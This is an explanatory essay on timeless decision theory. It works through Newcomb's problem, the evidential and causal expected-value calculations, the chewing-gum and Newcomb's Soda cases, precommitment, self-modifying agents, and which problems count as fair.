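# Timeless decision theory and the case for one-boxing as a policy

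## Newcomb's problem and the two standard answers

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Decision theory studies how an agent with certain beliefs and goals should choose among its options. Much of the case for TDT depends on a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem, on which the two leading theories of rational choice give opposite advice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) favors the option that usually leaves people rich. Causal decision theory (CDT) favors the other option because it pays a thousand dollars more whatever has already happened. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that agrees with EDT on Newcomb's problem but avoids the mistakes EDT seems to make elsewhere.

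### Two boxes and a predictor

You face two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Some time ago, a reliable predictor forecast your choice. She put the million in box B if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Nothing you do now can change what box B holds.

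| | Box B holds $1,000,000 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Yudkowsky's telling, you have watched the predictor play a thousand of these games against people like you, and she has been right every time, which makes the case for one-boxing more vivid. To do the same for two-boxing, he adds that box B may have no back, so a friend standing behind it can already see whether the million is there, though she can't signal to you.

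William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick called it "the most consequential party I have attended." He wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then introduced it to other philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), where he asked readers to imagine a being they were extremely confident could predict their choices. The Journal of Philosophy called what followed "Newcombmania." According to Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), Nozick returned to the problem twice, in a 1974 essay and in his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993).

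According to the 1969 paper, nearly everyone finds the right answer obvious, yet people "divide almost evenly on the problem," a remark quoted in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*. Philosophers still disagree. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, most recently surveyed academic philosophers in 2020. Its *Survey Results* list 39.03% for two-boxing, 31.19% for one-boxing, and 30.81% for some other answer. (The total slightly exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) These percentages cover 1,071 people. Another 714, two in five of everyone who took the survey, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Support for two-boxing was much stronger among specialists. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% chose both boxes and 21% chose one. The majority could be wrong, but the case for one-boxing conflicts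 with the view of most specialists surveyed.

### Two formulas for expected value

Under both CDT and EDT, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The theories differ on which probability to use.

EDT uses the probability of the outcome *given* the act. The formula comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's book of 1965, and Armendt writes it, in essentials, like this:

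V(A) = Σ P(Cᵢ | A) × V(A & Cᵢ)

Here A is an act and the Cᵢ are its possible consequences. P(C | A) is the ordinary conditional probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as P(C & A) / P(A) when P(A) is above zero. It measures how strongly the act, as evidence, points to the consequence. Yudkowsky's plain-English version of the rule is to do whatever you would be glad to hear you had done.

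CDT uses the probability that the outcome *would come about* if the agent performed the act. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built the theory on sentences of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen." In the same notation:

U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, then Cᵢ would happen) × V(A & Cᵢ)

Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, describes the difference between EDT and CDT using a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An EDT agent calculates the probability of each outcome from the graph as it stands. A CDT agent first removes every arrow that leads into the decision, so that the decision changes only the probabilities of things it causes.

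The theories usually agree. As Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory*, they do so wherever events correlate with the agent's act only because the act causes them. If I want tea, boiling the kettle is both evidence that I will have tea and a way of getting it. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there but does not cause it to be there.

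### The dominance argument for two boxes

A causal theorist reasons by cases. If box B is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only box B yields $1,000,000. If box B is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only box B yields nothing. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case, so the causal theorist concludes that it is the right choice. A friend who could see inside box B would hope that you take both, whether it was full or empty.

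The CDT formula gives the same result. Let q be your probability that box B is full. Because your act cannot change the contents, the same q belongs in both sums:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Once the contents of the boxes are fixed, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, however often the predictor has been right.

Reasoning by cases is safe, though, only if the states are independent of the acts. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for a test. She might reason that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she would have a nicer week if she didn't study. But she is more likely to pass if she studies, so she shouldn't treat "pass" and "fail" as fixed while she compares her options.

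Many readers whose letters were covered in a Scientific American column (1974) objected that dominance reasoning assumes *probabilistic* independence, which Newcomb's problem lacks because a full box is far more likely if you take only one box. Causal theorists answer that dominance reasoning fails for the student because studying helps cause a pass. They see no reason to care that an act and a state are correlated if the act has no influence on the state. Yudkowsky accordingly includes this causal condition in his statement of their principle, which says that if you prefer one act to another both given X and given not-X, and your choice cannot causally affect X, you should prefer that act. The dominance argument is therefore valid if causal independence is enough, and the two camps disagree mostly about whether it is.

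### The evidential calculation

An evidential theorist puts the predictor's record straight into the sum. Let p be her accuracy, the same for one-boxers as for two-boxers, and count each dollar as one unit of value. If you take only box B, the probability that it is full is p. If you take both, it is full only when she has made a mistake, which has probability 1 − p. That gives:

V(one box) = p × $1,000,000

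V(both boxes) = p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

| Accuracy of the predictor | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives p = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 50.05%. Above that accuracy, EDT favors taking only box B. The threshold is close to 50% because the prize in box B is a thousand times the guaranteed amount in box A, so even slight evidence about box B outweighs the contents of box A. The puzzle therefore doesn't require a superhuman predictor, and an acquaintance who reads people a little better than chance would be enough.

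The argument that EDT recommends one-boxing relies partly on the assumption that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose a predictor fills box B for everybody in a town where 90% of people one-box. She is right 90% of the time, but her forecasts carry no information about any particular person, so an evidential theorist who knew her method would take both boxes. For EDT to recommend one-boxing, the probability of a full box must be higher for one-boxers than for two-boxers by more than 0.001, the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. Yudkowsky and Soares note that EDT also does not yield one-boxing for an agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes, since the conditional probability on an act of probability zero is undefined.

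### Chewing gum, and what it does to EDT

Judged by Newcomb's problem alone, EDT would look like the better guide for anyone who wants to be rich. Its critics point to a different family of cases, which philosophers usually call Solomon's problem after Gibbard and Harper's variant about the biblical king. Nozick included an early version in his 1969 paper, and Yudkowsky's version uses chewing gum.

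A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. Then a second study reports that most gum-chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks down the deaths by gene:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows. A test-tube experiment suggests why: the saliva it produces can kill the bacteria that form the abscesses. People with the gene are highly susceptible to abscesses and also tend to chew gum, and that is where the alarming correlation in the first study comes from. (The two studies do not quite fit together, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%. Nothing in the argument hangs on it.)

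Suppose an agent knows these statistics but nothing special about herself, and that, for illustration, 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene. Under EDT, she calculates that her chance of early death given that she chews is 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 85%. Given that she abstains, it is 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11%, or about 15%, so she decides not to chew gum.

Under CDT, she holds her probability of having the gene fixed at some value g, because chewing cannot give her the gene or take it away. Her risk is then 8 + 81g percent if she chews and 11 + 88g percent if she abstains. Chewing is safer by 3 + 7g percentage points, which ranges from 3 points if she is sure she lacks the gene to 10 if she is sure she has it, so she chews.

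Here CDT looks plainly right. The evidential agent has turned down a protective treatment to avoid a bad sign, and her genes are unchanged. Altair makes the same point with *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that, on the paper's assumption, makes people fond of cats and sometimes makes them ill. If s is the small pleasure of adoring cats and B the large harm of the illness, an agent under EDT will adore cats only if s/B is greater than the difference that adoring them makes to the probability of illness. Altair objects to there being any such condition, whatever its exact form, because adoring cats doesn't infect anyone.

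Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defense." A person with the gene presumably notices an urge to chew. Once she has noticed it, chewing gives her no further evidence that she has the gene, so EDT permits her to chew. The reply may well succeed, but its proponents believe that the same reasoning leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An evidential theorist who relies on it therefore gives up the answer that attracted one-boxers to EDT.

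Gibbard and Harper thought that the two problems have the same structure. In each, a fact that is already settled determines whether you get the large good, your act is a sign of that fact, and you can also take a small sure gain. On that view, a consistent person must either take both boxes and chew the gum, or take one box and abstain. Many people would rather take one box and chew. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Nozick, who favored taking both boxes, asked them what difference between the cases makes it right to follow dominance in one and not in the other. He added that even if nobody could find such a difference, it would not follow that one should take both boxes, because Newcomb's problem would still be the less clear case and somebody ought to explain why.

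### Acts, policies and procedures

The two sides disagree partly because they are assessing different things. An *act* is something an agent does on one occasion, such as picking up box B this afternoon. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it may meet, such as "take only box B whenever a reliable predictor has set the terms." A *decision procedure* is the method an agent uses to get from its beliefs and goals to a choice, such as working through the EDT or CDT formula. People can share a policy without sharing a procedure. A man with a superstition against carrying two things at once will one-box as dependably as an evidential theorist, but the two would choose differently in other situations, such as shopping for groceries.

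The dominance argument compares two acts while holding the contents of box B fixed. The observation that one-boxers end up rich compares two kinds of people, for whom the contents of the box differ. Both claims can be true, so a causal theorist can agree that it pays to be the sort of person who takes one box and still maintain that anyone standing in front of the boxes should take both. When one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich, causal theorists usually answer that the predictor has offered a large reward for being irrational.

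Yudkowsky proposed TDT as a theory on which one-boxing is rational as well as profitable. He published it through the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever anyone runs or predicts that computation. The agent takes one box because the predictor's forecast depends on that output, and it chews the gum because the CGTA gene does not. Gibbard and Harper had ruled out this pair of answers. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, keeps the idea that a decision is the output of a computation. *Timeless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong, now lists FDT as TDT's replacement.

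## Choosing a decision procedure in advance

Nozick had asked what difference between the two problems could justify both taking one box and chewing the gum. Yudkowsky starts his reply by supposing that an agent could decide before the predictor made her forecast. Even an agent who follows CDT would then arrange to leave box A behind.

### Binding yourself before the forecast

Precommitment means binding yourself in advance to a later act. Yudkowsky imagines that humans have evolved the ability to make resolutions they cannot break. Suppose a CDT agent has this ability and knows that she will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. If she resolves today to take only box B, the predictor will notice and fill the box, so her resolution *causes* her to get $1,000,000. If she makes no resolution, she will take both boxes tomorrow, the predictor will foresee this, and she will get $1,000. She therefore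 makes the resolution, though she may regret it a little once the box is full.

Both sides accept that you should commit yourself to taking one box if you can do so before the prediction. Wolfgang Schwarz defends two-boxing in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, but he calls this uncontroversial.

In the gum case, by contrast, a CDT agent who knows that she will be offered gum has no reason to bind herself to refuse it, because resolving to refuse can't change her genes and chewing protects her either way. Yudkowsky offers this contrast as the structural difference Nozick wanted. A causal theorist can accept the difference and still take both boxes if she never had the chance to bind herself.

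### Sophisticated and resolute choosers

Needing to bind yourself is often a sign that something is wrong with your preferences. Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast because he expects to want the wrong thing when he hears the Sirens. Decision theorists call such a person a *sophisticated chooser*. She treats her later self as another player with different priorities, and she gives something up to control what that player does.

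The Allais paradox shows how preferences that change in this way can cost money. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose you are one of them. At noon I will roll a hundred-sided die, and the game will continue only if it shows 34 or less. If the game continues, a switch determines your prize at 12:05. Setting Y pays $2,400, and setting X gives you a 33/34 chance of $2,500. The switch starts at Y. Before noon, the two settings amount to the 34% and 33% gambles, so you pay me a penny to move the switch to X. If the game continues after the roll, you prefer the certain $2,400 and pay me another penny to move the switch back to Y.

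A sophisticated chooser would foresee the second payment and might pay someone to lock the switch. The philosopher Edward McClennen, whose 1985 work Yudkowsky discusses, considered this second best because people who pay for locks end up with less than people who don't need them. He recommended being *resolute*, which means adopting a plan and carrying it out without any outside device. Yudkowsky thinks it would be better still not to need resolve. When the time comes, a *dynamically consistent* agent makes the choice she would earlier have wanted to bind herself to.

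CDT seems to fail by that standard. Before the forecast, a CDT agent would pay for a device that forces her to take only box B, but after the forecast she would pay to get rid of it.

The causal theorist has a good reply, which another of McClennen's examples helps to explain. Row moves first and Column second, and each cell gives Row's payoff followed by Column's:

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
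|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row does. Row expects U, so she plays D, and they get 2 each. If Column could convincingly commit to No-U, Row would play No-D and Column would get 3. He would give up 0.2 to make that commitment, which would leave him with 2.8. His preferences would stay the same throughout, since he would still rather have 4 than 3 and would commit only to influence Row.

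A causal theorist can describe Newcomb's problem in the same way. At every moment, the agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and $1,000 to nothing. She binds herself early to influence the predictor, which she can no longer do after the forecast, so she has not reversed any preference.

### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky answers that we should compare people who perform the same act at the same time and differ only in when they decided on it. If they get the same outcome, deciding earlier brought no benefit. Timing could matter in the game between Row and Column, because Row might not believe a resolution that Column makes only mentally. But Newcomb's predictor is as accurate about undecided people as about resolved ones, so people who one-box on the spur of the moment find the million just as reliably. The causal theorist will object that the early deciders caused their million to be there,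 whereas the late ones merely received it. Yudkowsky admits that his argument "only thinly conceals" the original disagreement, and he tries to show what is wrong with the objection by inventing a problem in which the evidential theorist would have to make a similar one.

In Newcomb's Soda, you are about to take part in a trial that randomly assigns each subject one of two sodas with equal probability. The Chocolate Soda causes a subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda does the same for vanilla. After drinking your soda, you choose chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000 after the study, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

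An EDT agent would value the ice creams like this:

| When she makes the decision | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Before drinking the soda | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| After drinking the soda | $900,000 | $101,000 |

If she commits to a flavor before drinking, her commitment is no evidence about which soda she will get. The chance of the million is 50% either way and vanilla adds $1,000, so she would commit to vanilla. If she waits until after drinking, choosing chocolate is evidence that she drank the Chocolate Soda. The expected value of chocolate is then $900,000 (0.9 × $1,000,000), compared with $101,000 for vanilla (0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000), so she would choose chocolate unless she were already bound to vanilla. A CDT agent chooses vanilla at both times, because the choice of ice cream doesn't affect which soda the agent gets.

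Yudkowsky makes the desire subconscious so that the agent can't use the tickle defense, which relies on her noticing an urge. He finds the 90% figure plausible because people are so good at rationalizing what they already want. The figure is less plausible for an agent who always follows the EDT formula, since a hidden craving couldn't influence her choice, and she could then infer little about herself from the figures for other people. The example works better for someone who only roughly follows EDT.

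An evidential theorist could say that EDT is not inconsistent here, because an early decision and a late one carry different news. Yudkowsky thinks we should reject this excuse, and that in fairness we must then also reject the causal theorist's excuse that early and late decisions have different effects. We make decisions for the sake of their outcomes, so only a difference in outcome should count.

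But the two cases are not quite parallel. In Newcomb's problem, late one-boxers do as well on average as early ones. In the Soda case, people who commit to vanilla before drinking average $501,000, while people who choose it at the last second average $101,000, because most of them drank the Vanilla Soda. The outcomes match only among people who drank the same soda. A causal theorist will point out that this comparison holds the past fixed, as her own method does, and that with the contents of box B fixed, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Yudkowsky therefore needs a rule about what to hold fixed, which he gives later when he says what makes a problem fair.

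### Four friends and a weighted average

Yudkowsky tried both problems, with 90% accuracy in each, on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. One friend took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box. Two of them chose vanilla immediately, and the third first said chocolate but reconsidered and chose vanilla. We can learn almost nothing about people in general from four of the author's friends, but their answers do show that some newcomers find one box and vanilla an attractive combination.

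When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he similarly found that few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT does. They argued that committing to one box makes the million likely. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box if both boxes were transparent, even though EDT recommends two-boxing in that version.

In 1993 Nozick suggested that people might weigh evidential and causal expected value together. That would explain why someone takes one box and chews gum, because the evidential stakes in Newcomb's problem are so much larger than the causal ones. But it can't explain one box and vanilla. Let w be the weight on the evidential value and 1 − w the weight on the causal value. With 90% accuracy, one-boxing leads by $799,000 on the evidential calculation and two-boxing leads by $1,000 on the causal one. The agent takes one box if

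w × $799,000 > (1 − w) × $1,000

which is true when w is greater than 1/800. In the Soda case, chocolate leads by $799,000 on the evidential calculation and vanilla by $1,000 on the causal one, so w must again exceed 1/800 for her to choose chocolate. Anyone who uses the same weight in both problems and takes one box must also eat chocolate. The three friends were either inconsistent or following some other principle. Yudkowsky's guess is that they chose what they would have wanted to precommit to.

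### An inconsistency after the prediction

The claim that an early decision has different effects helps CDT only while the agent can still influence the predictor. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz discusses a puzzle from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* where the agent has no such influence. A reliable predictor has already put $100 in an opaque box if he expected you to take only that box. You first choose whether to take only that box or also a second one, which adds no money. You then bet on whether his prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, while a bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25.

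| Your two choices | He predicted one box | He predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, a CDT agent trusts the predictor and bets that he was accurate, so she ends up in the first or third row. But the fourth row pays $50 more than the first whatever he predicted, and the second pays $50 more than the third. At the start, she would pay to bind herself to one of the better plans, even though it is already too late to affect the prediction.

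This is more damaging to CDT than Newcomb's problem, because the standard argument for two-boxing relies on never choosing an option that pays less in every state. An evidential theorist can take the first row and expect $125. The puzzle is evidence that CDT is dynamically inconsistent by its own standards, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is right.

### Rewriting the procedure

Yudkowsky's more general argument does not require any preference between outcomes to change. He calls a decision procedure *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. The easiest example is an agent who can edit her own source code. Suppose she follows CDT, expects to face Newcomb's problem, and considers two options before the predictor examines her.

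If she keeps CDT, she will take both boxes and the predictor will leave box B empty, so she gets $1,000. If she instead adds an exception to take only box B in Newcomb's problem, the predictor will foresee this and fill the box, so she gets $1,000,000. Both payoffs are causal consequences of what she does now, so CDT recommends adding the exception, even though she will then no longer follow CDT in Newcomb's problem.

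Even if she found a third procedure better than either, she would still want to replace CDT. The argument applies to people as well as computer programs, since a person who thinks about Newcomb's problem beforehand and regrets being a two-boxer is also reflectively inconsistent.

A causal decision theorist could avoid the regret by valuing CDT for its own sake. Isaac Asimov reportedly said that he would take only box A, and Yudkowsky imagines a causal theorist with similar pride, who would not compromise her clear thinking for any bribe. Such an agent is consistent only because she cares more about how she decides than about what she gets. That priority is hard to admire if box B might hold a cure for her daughter's cancer.

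A decision procedure is not reflectively inconsistent merely because an agent using it envies luckier people. A gum-chewer with the CGTA gene may wish for different genes, but a different procedure would not help her throat. Even wishing for a different procedure does not always show a flaw in the current one, since a tyrant could threaten anyone who reasons well. Yudkowsky therefore limits the charge of reflective inconsistency to problems he considers fair.

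Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses Brian Skyrms's idea of a *self-recommending* rule, one that ranks itself among the best rules to adopt. We shouldn't expect any rule to do this if the agent knows she will forget evidence, acquire different values, or fail to follow the rule. A recovering alcoholic, for example, may sensibly avoid a bar even though the best plan would be to go and not drink. Meacham therefore considers only agents who update on evidence properly, keep the same values, and expect to follow their rule. He finds that neither EDT nor CDT is always self-recommending for them.

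Yudkowsky noted in 2010 that he had never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected value of whole decision procedures. Demski's *Understanding Trust* has since sketched some results on which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself. These include results for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

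### Is the inability to bind yourself a defect?

A causal theorist may blame the agent's situation rather than the theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne did so in 2004 when discussing a puzzle that has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Whatever she does about the others, accepting any particular piece makes her slightly better off, so under either CDT or EDT she accepts them all and finishes at −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne consider Eve rational and think she lacks only the ability to bind herself.

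Meacham rejects this defense because giving Eve the option of binding herself changes her problem, and doing well in the new problem doesn't help her in the original one. The defense is also weaker because a rule can help people who can't bind themselves. Under Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, you choose the act that you would initially have wanted to bind yourself to, even if you had no way to do so and made no earlier promise to yourself.

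Schwarz is more sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents could bind themselves. But he thinks that an agent who has bound herself to one-boxing makes no decision when she takes the box, because she is carrying out an old plan like an automaton. It can therefore be rational to *end up* one-boxing without ever being rational to *decide* to. Whether a procedure is worth having is a separate question from whether its merits carry over to the acts it produces.

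### What a CDT agent would turn herself into

The rewriting argument shows that CDT recommends its own replacement. It does not show that the replacement is TDT.

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite herself at noon. A morning predictor has already scanned her and either filled his box or left it empty. An evening predictor will scan her after the change. Rewriting herself to one-box will cause the evening predictor to fill his box, so she does it. But nothing she does at noon can change what is in the morning predictor's box. By the dominance argument, a successor who takes both boxes in the morning game gets $1,000 more than one who takes only box B. So she creates a successor who one-boxes in the evening game and two-boxes in the morning one, even if the morning scan was good enough for the predictor to foresee the rewriting and everything after it.

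Meacham describes a case in which the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent who can bind herself at any time in her life still can't influence that prediction, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), CDT at time t recommends becoming an agent that forever does what would have been best according to the causal relations as they stood at t. This successor does well in Newcomblike problems that begin after t and badly in those that began earlier.

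They illustrate this with an agent that must play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Before the copying, a CDT agent sees that if it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will cooperate too, so it gets 2 instead of 1. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it treats the copy as a separate agent that cooperates with some fixed probability p. Defecting then yields 2p + 1 and cooperating yields 2p, so it stays a defector, even though its values are the same and the two copies will still act alike.

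Arbital's article *Son of CDT* uses that name for the successor, which gives "magical significance" to the moment when its parent wrote its code. It one-boxes if the predictor examined the successor itself, and two-boxes if the predictor examined the parent and worked out what the parent would create. Its choice depends on where the predictor's information came from, whatever the date of the game. If a predictor plays next year using a scan from before the rewriting, the successor still two-boxes. Any agents the successor builds inherit the same special moment.

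This weakness costs a CDT agent more when it faces blackmail. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has a wealthy AI agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he obtains the code, but before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. An agent known to do this would be safe. But a CDT agent thinks that the researcher's prediction depends on the old code, which it can't now affect. If the blackmail is coming anyway, it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. If it is certain that he has predicted it will pay, it would even spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten. Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons.

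Yudkowsky's paper claims more than this supports. He describes Gloria, who always makes the choice that agents benefit most from being disposed to make, and Reena, a CDT agent who can make binding resolutions. Reena resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in any Newcomblike problem, and Yudkowsky concludes that she "transforms herself wholly into Gloria." His reasoning works when Reena resolves before the predictor acts on information about her, but it gives her no reason to imitate Gloria against the morning predictor. The abstract makes the narrower claim that a CDT agent would choose to imitate a timeless one "on a large class of problems."

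A defender of TDT can reply that this counts against CDT. The morning and evening predictors may be equally accurate and offer the same prizes, yet the successor treats them differently because of when they collected their data. Soares and Fallenstein draw this conclusion, and they reject the hope that a CDT agent could be left to repair its own procedure. They contrast the CDT agent with one that expects the researcher's model of it to reach the same conclusion about rewriting as it does. Because of this expectation, the second agent rewrites itself and escapes the blackmail. A causal theorist will answer that this agent is counting on an influence it doesn't have, and that the difference in timing between the two predictors is exactly what should matter under CDT.

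Which procedure is worth having also depends on what problems you expect. Schwarz describes "Newcomb's Revenge," in which a demon fills the opaque box only if you are someone who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game, but people who would one-box in the original get $1,000, and people who would two-box get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this game is less likely or less fair than Newcomb's. A commenter on his post replied that people judge one another's trustworthiness all the time, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz wondered how many of these everyday cases would still resemble Newcomb's problem once we count how much people care about integrity and reputation. The commenter is probably right that such demons are rare, but then the case for becoming a one-boxer depends partly on which problems are common.

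Moving the choice to an earlier date doesn't make CDT recommend one-boxing when the forecast was made before that date. In the causal version of Meacham's cohesive theory, an agent who considers what she would have bound herself to at the start of her life still can't cause a forecast made before then. Soares and Fallenstein similarly find that a version of CDT that chooses whole policies refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays in the Retro Blackmail problem. To recommend one-boxing against every reliable predictor, a theory has to treat the forecast as depending on the agent's choice even when she couldn't have caused it.

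## What winning means: problems that pay for decisions alone

One-boxers often ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxing is rational. The question is an objection to two-boxing only if getting rich is a sign of choosing well, and sometimes it isn't. A lottery winner gets rich, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. Yudkowsky therefore counts poor results against an agent only if she does worse than others systematically and foreseeably. Yet this standard also counts against the gum-chewer with the CGTA gene, who is right to chew even though she can expect to do worse than people who avoid gum.

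### A prize for alphabetical order

In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, a superintelligent being shows you box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. The being will kill your three-year-old daughter unless you choose the box that comes first in the alphabet *because* it comes first. It reads your thoughts as you choose, so taking box A to save her won't work. Most people would fail, since they can't stop thinking about consequences. An agent able to edit her own source code could save the child by adding an exception that makes her pick alphabetically, without calculating anything, when she chooses between two labeled boxes during one particular hour.

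In a gentler version, a predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box A only if she expects you to choose alphabetically. People who choose that way get rich, while those who weigh consequences miss out and would gladly rewrite themselves to choose alphabetically, so they are reflectively inconsistent here. None of this makes alphabetical order a sensible way to decide anything.

Causal theorists say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and they think her game is another case of this kind. They can add that it is easy to invent a predictor who punishes the followers of any rival theory. Yudkowsky agrees and gives an example. At 7 a.m. the predictor examines Quenya and leaves box B empty if she follows the rival theory, Q. The predictor fills box B for anyone who doesn't follow Q. Everyone in this game takes both boxes, including the followers of Q, because their choice doesn't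 affect what is in box B. Quenya, who follows Q, ends up poorer than the others, and she could not have prevented this by choosing differently.

Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, fills box B for anyone she expects to take only that box, including a man who is superstitious about carrying two things at once. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, she "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers." They also point out that we already know choosing by alphabetical order is a bad rule, because it gives bad answers in nearly every other problem. Saying that a problem rewards irrationality can explain why a rule known to be bad sometimes does well. Using the same explanation against a new theory assumes that the theory is irrational, which the causal theorist has to prove.

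### What the payoff may depend on

Yudkowsky separates the two kinds of case by which facts about the agent a problem's *mechanism* uses. The mechanism is the full procedure for working out what each agent gets, and it may include flipping coins and changing things in the world.

A problem is *decision-determined* if the only such fact is the agent's decision-type, meaning the choice she would make in that problem, being the agent she is. It is *action-determined* if the only such fact is an act she has already performed. Newcomb's problem runs like this:

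| Time | Step | Fact about the agent that the step uses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m. | The predictor fills box B if the agent is the type to take only that box | Her decision-type |
| 8 a.m. | The agent takes one box or both | Her decision-type |
| Afterwards | The agent receives whatever is in the boxes she took | Her act, which follows from her decision-type |

At 7 a.m. the agent hasn't acted, so the first step can't depend on an act she has already performed. Newcomb's problem is therefore not action-determined. But her name, genes and reasoning can affect the steps only through the choice she ends up making, so the problem is decision-determined.

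A temporary resolution doesn't count towards an agent's decision-type. Someone who resolves to take one box, waits for the forecast and then takes both was a two-boxer from the start. If a seizure might jerk her hand towards the wrong box, the mechanism has to include that risk as a chance event after her decision.

We can turn any action-determined problem into a decision-determined one by replacing "the button she pressed" with "the button she is the type to press." We can't do the reverse with Newcomb's problem, because at 7 a.m. there is no completed act to put in place of the type. Yudkowsky grants that it sounds fair to hold people accountable only for what they have done, not for what somebody thinks they will do. He also holds that no agent can outperform a CDT agent on action-determined problems. Everything that depends on the agent in those problems comes after her act, and CDT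 accounts for all of the act's effects.

The gum case is not decision-determined, since the death rates depend on a gene as well as on chewing. Newcomb's Soda is decision-determined, at least for people whose choice the soda can't sway, because the soda is assigned at random and the payoff otherwise depends only on the choice of ice cream. Among them, those who choose vanilla therefore average $1,000 more than those who choose chocolate.

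This gives Yudkowsky a rule for comparing two decisions. The rule holds fixed whatever the mechanism determines without using the decision-type, and lets the rest vary. The soda stays fixed while the contents of box B vary with the decision-type, so the rule recommends choosing vanilla ice cream and taking only box B. A causal theorist can still object to comparing decision-types at all.

### Two vaccines and a coin

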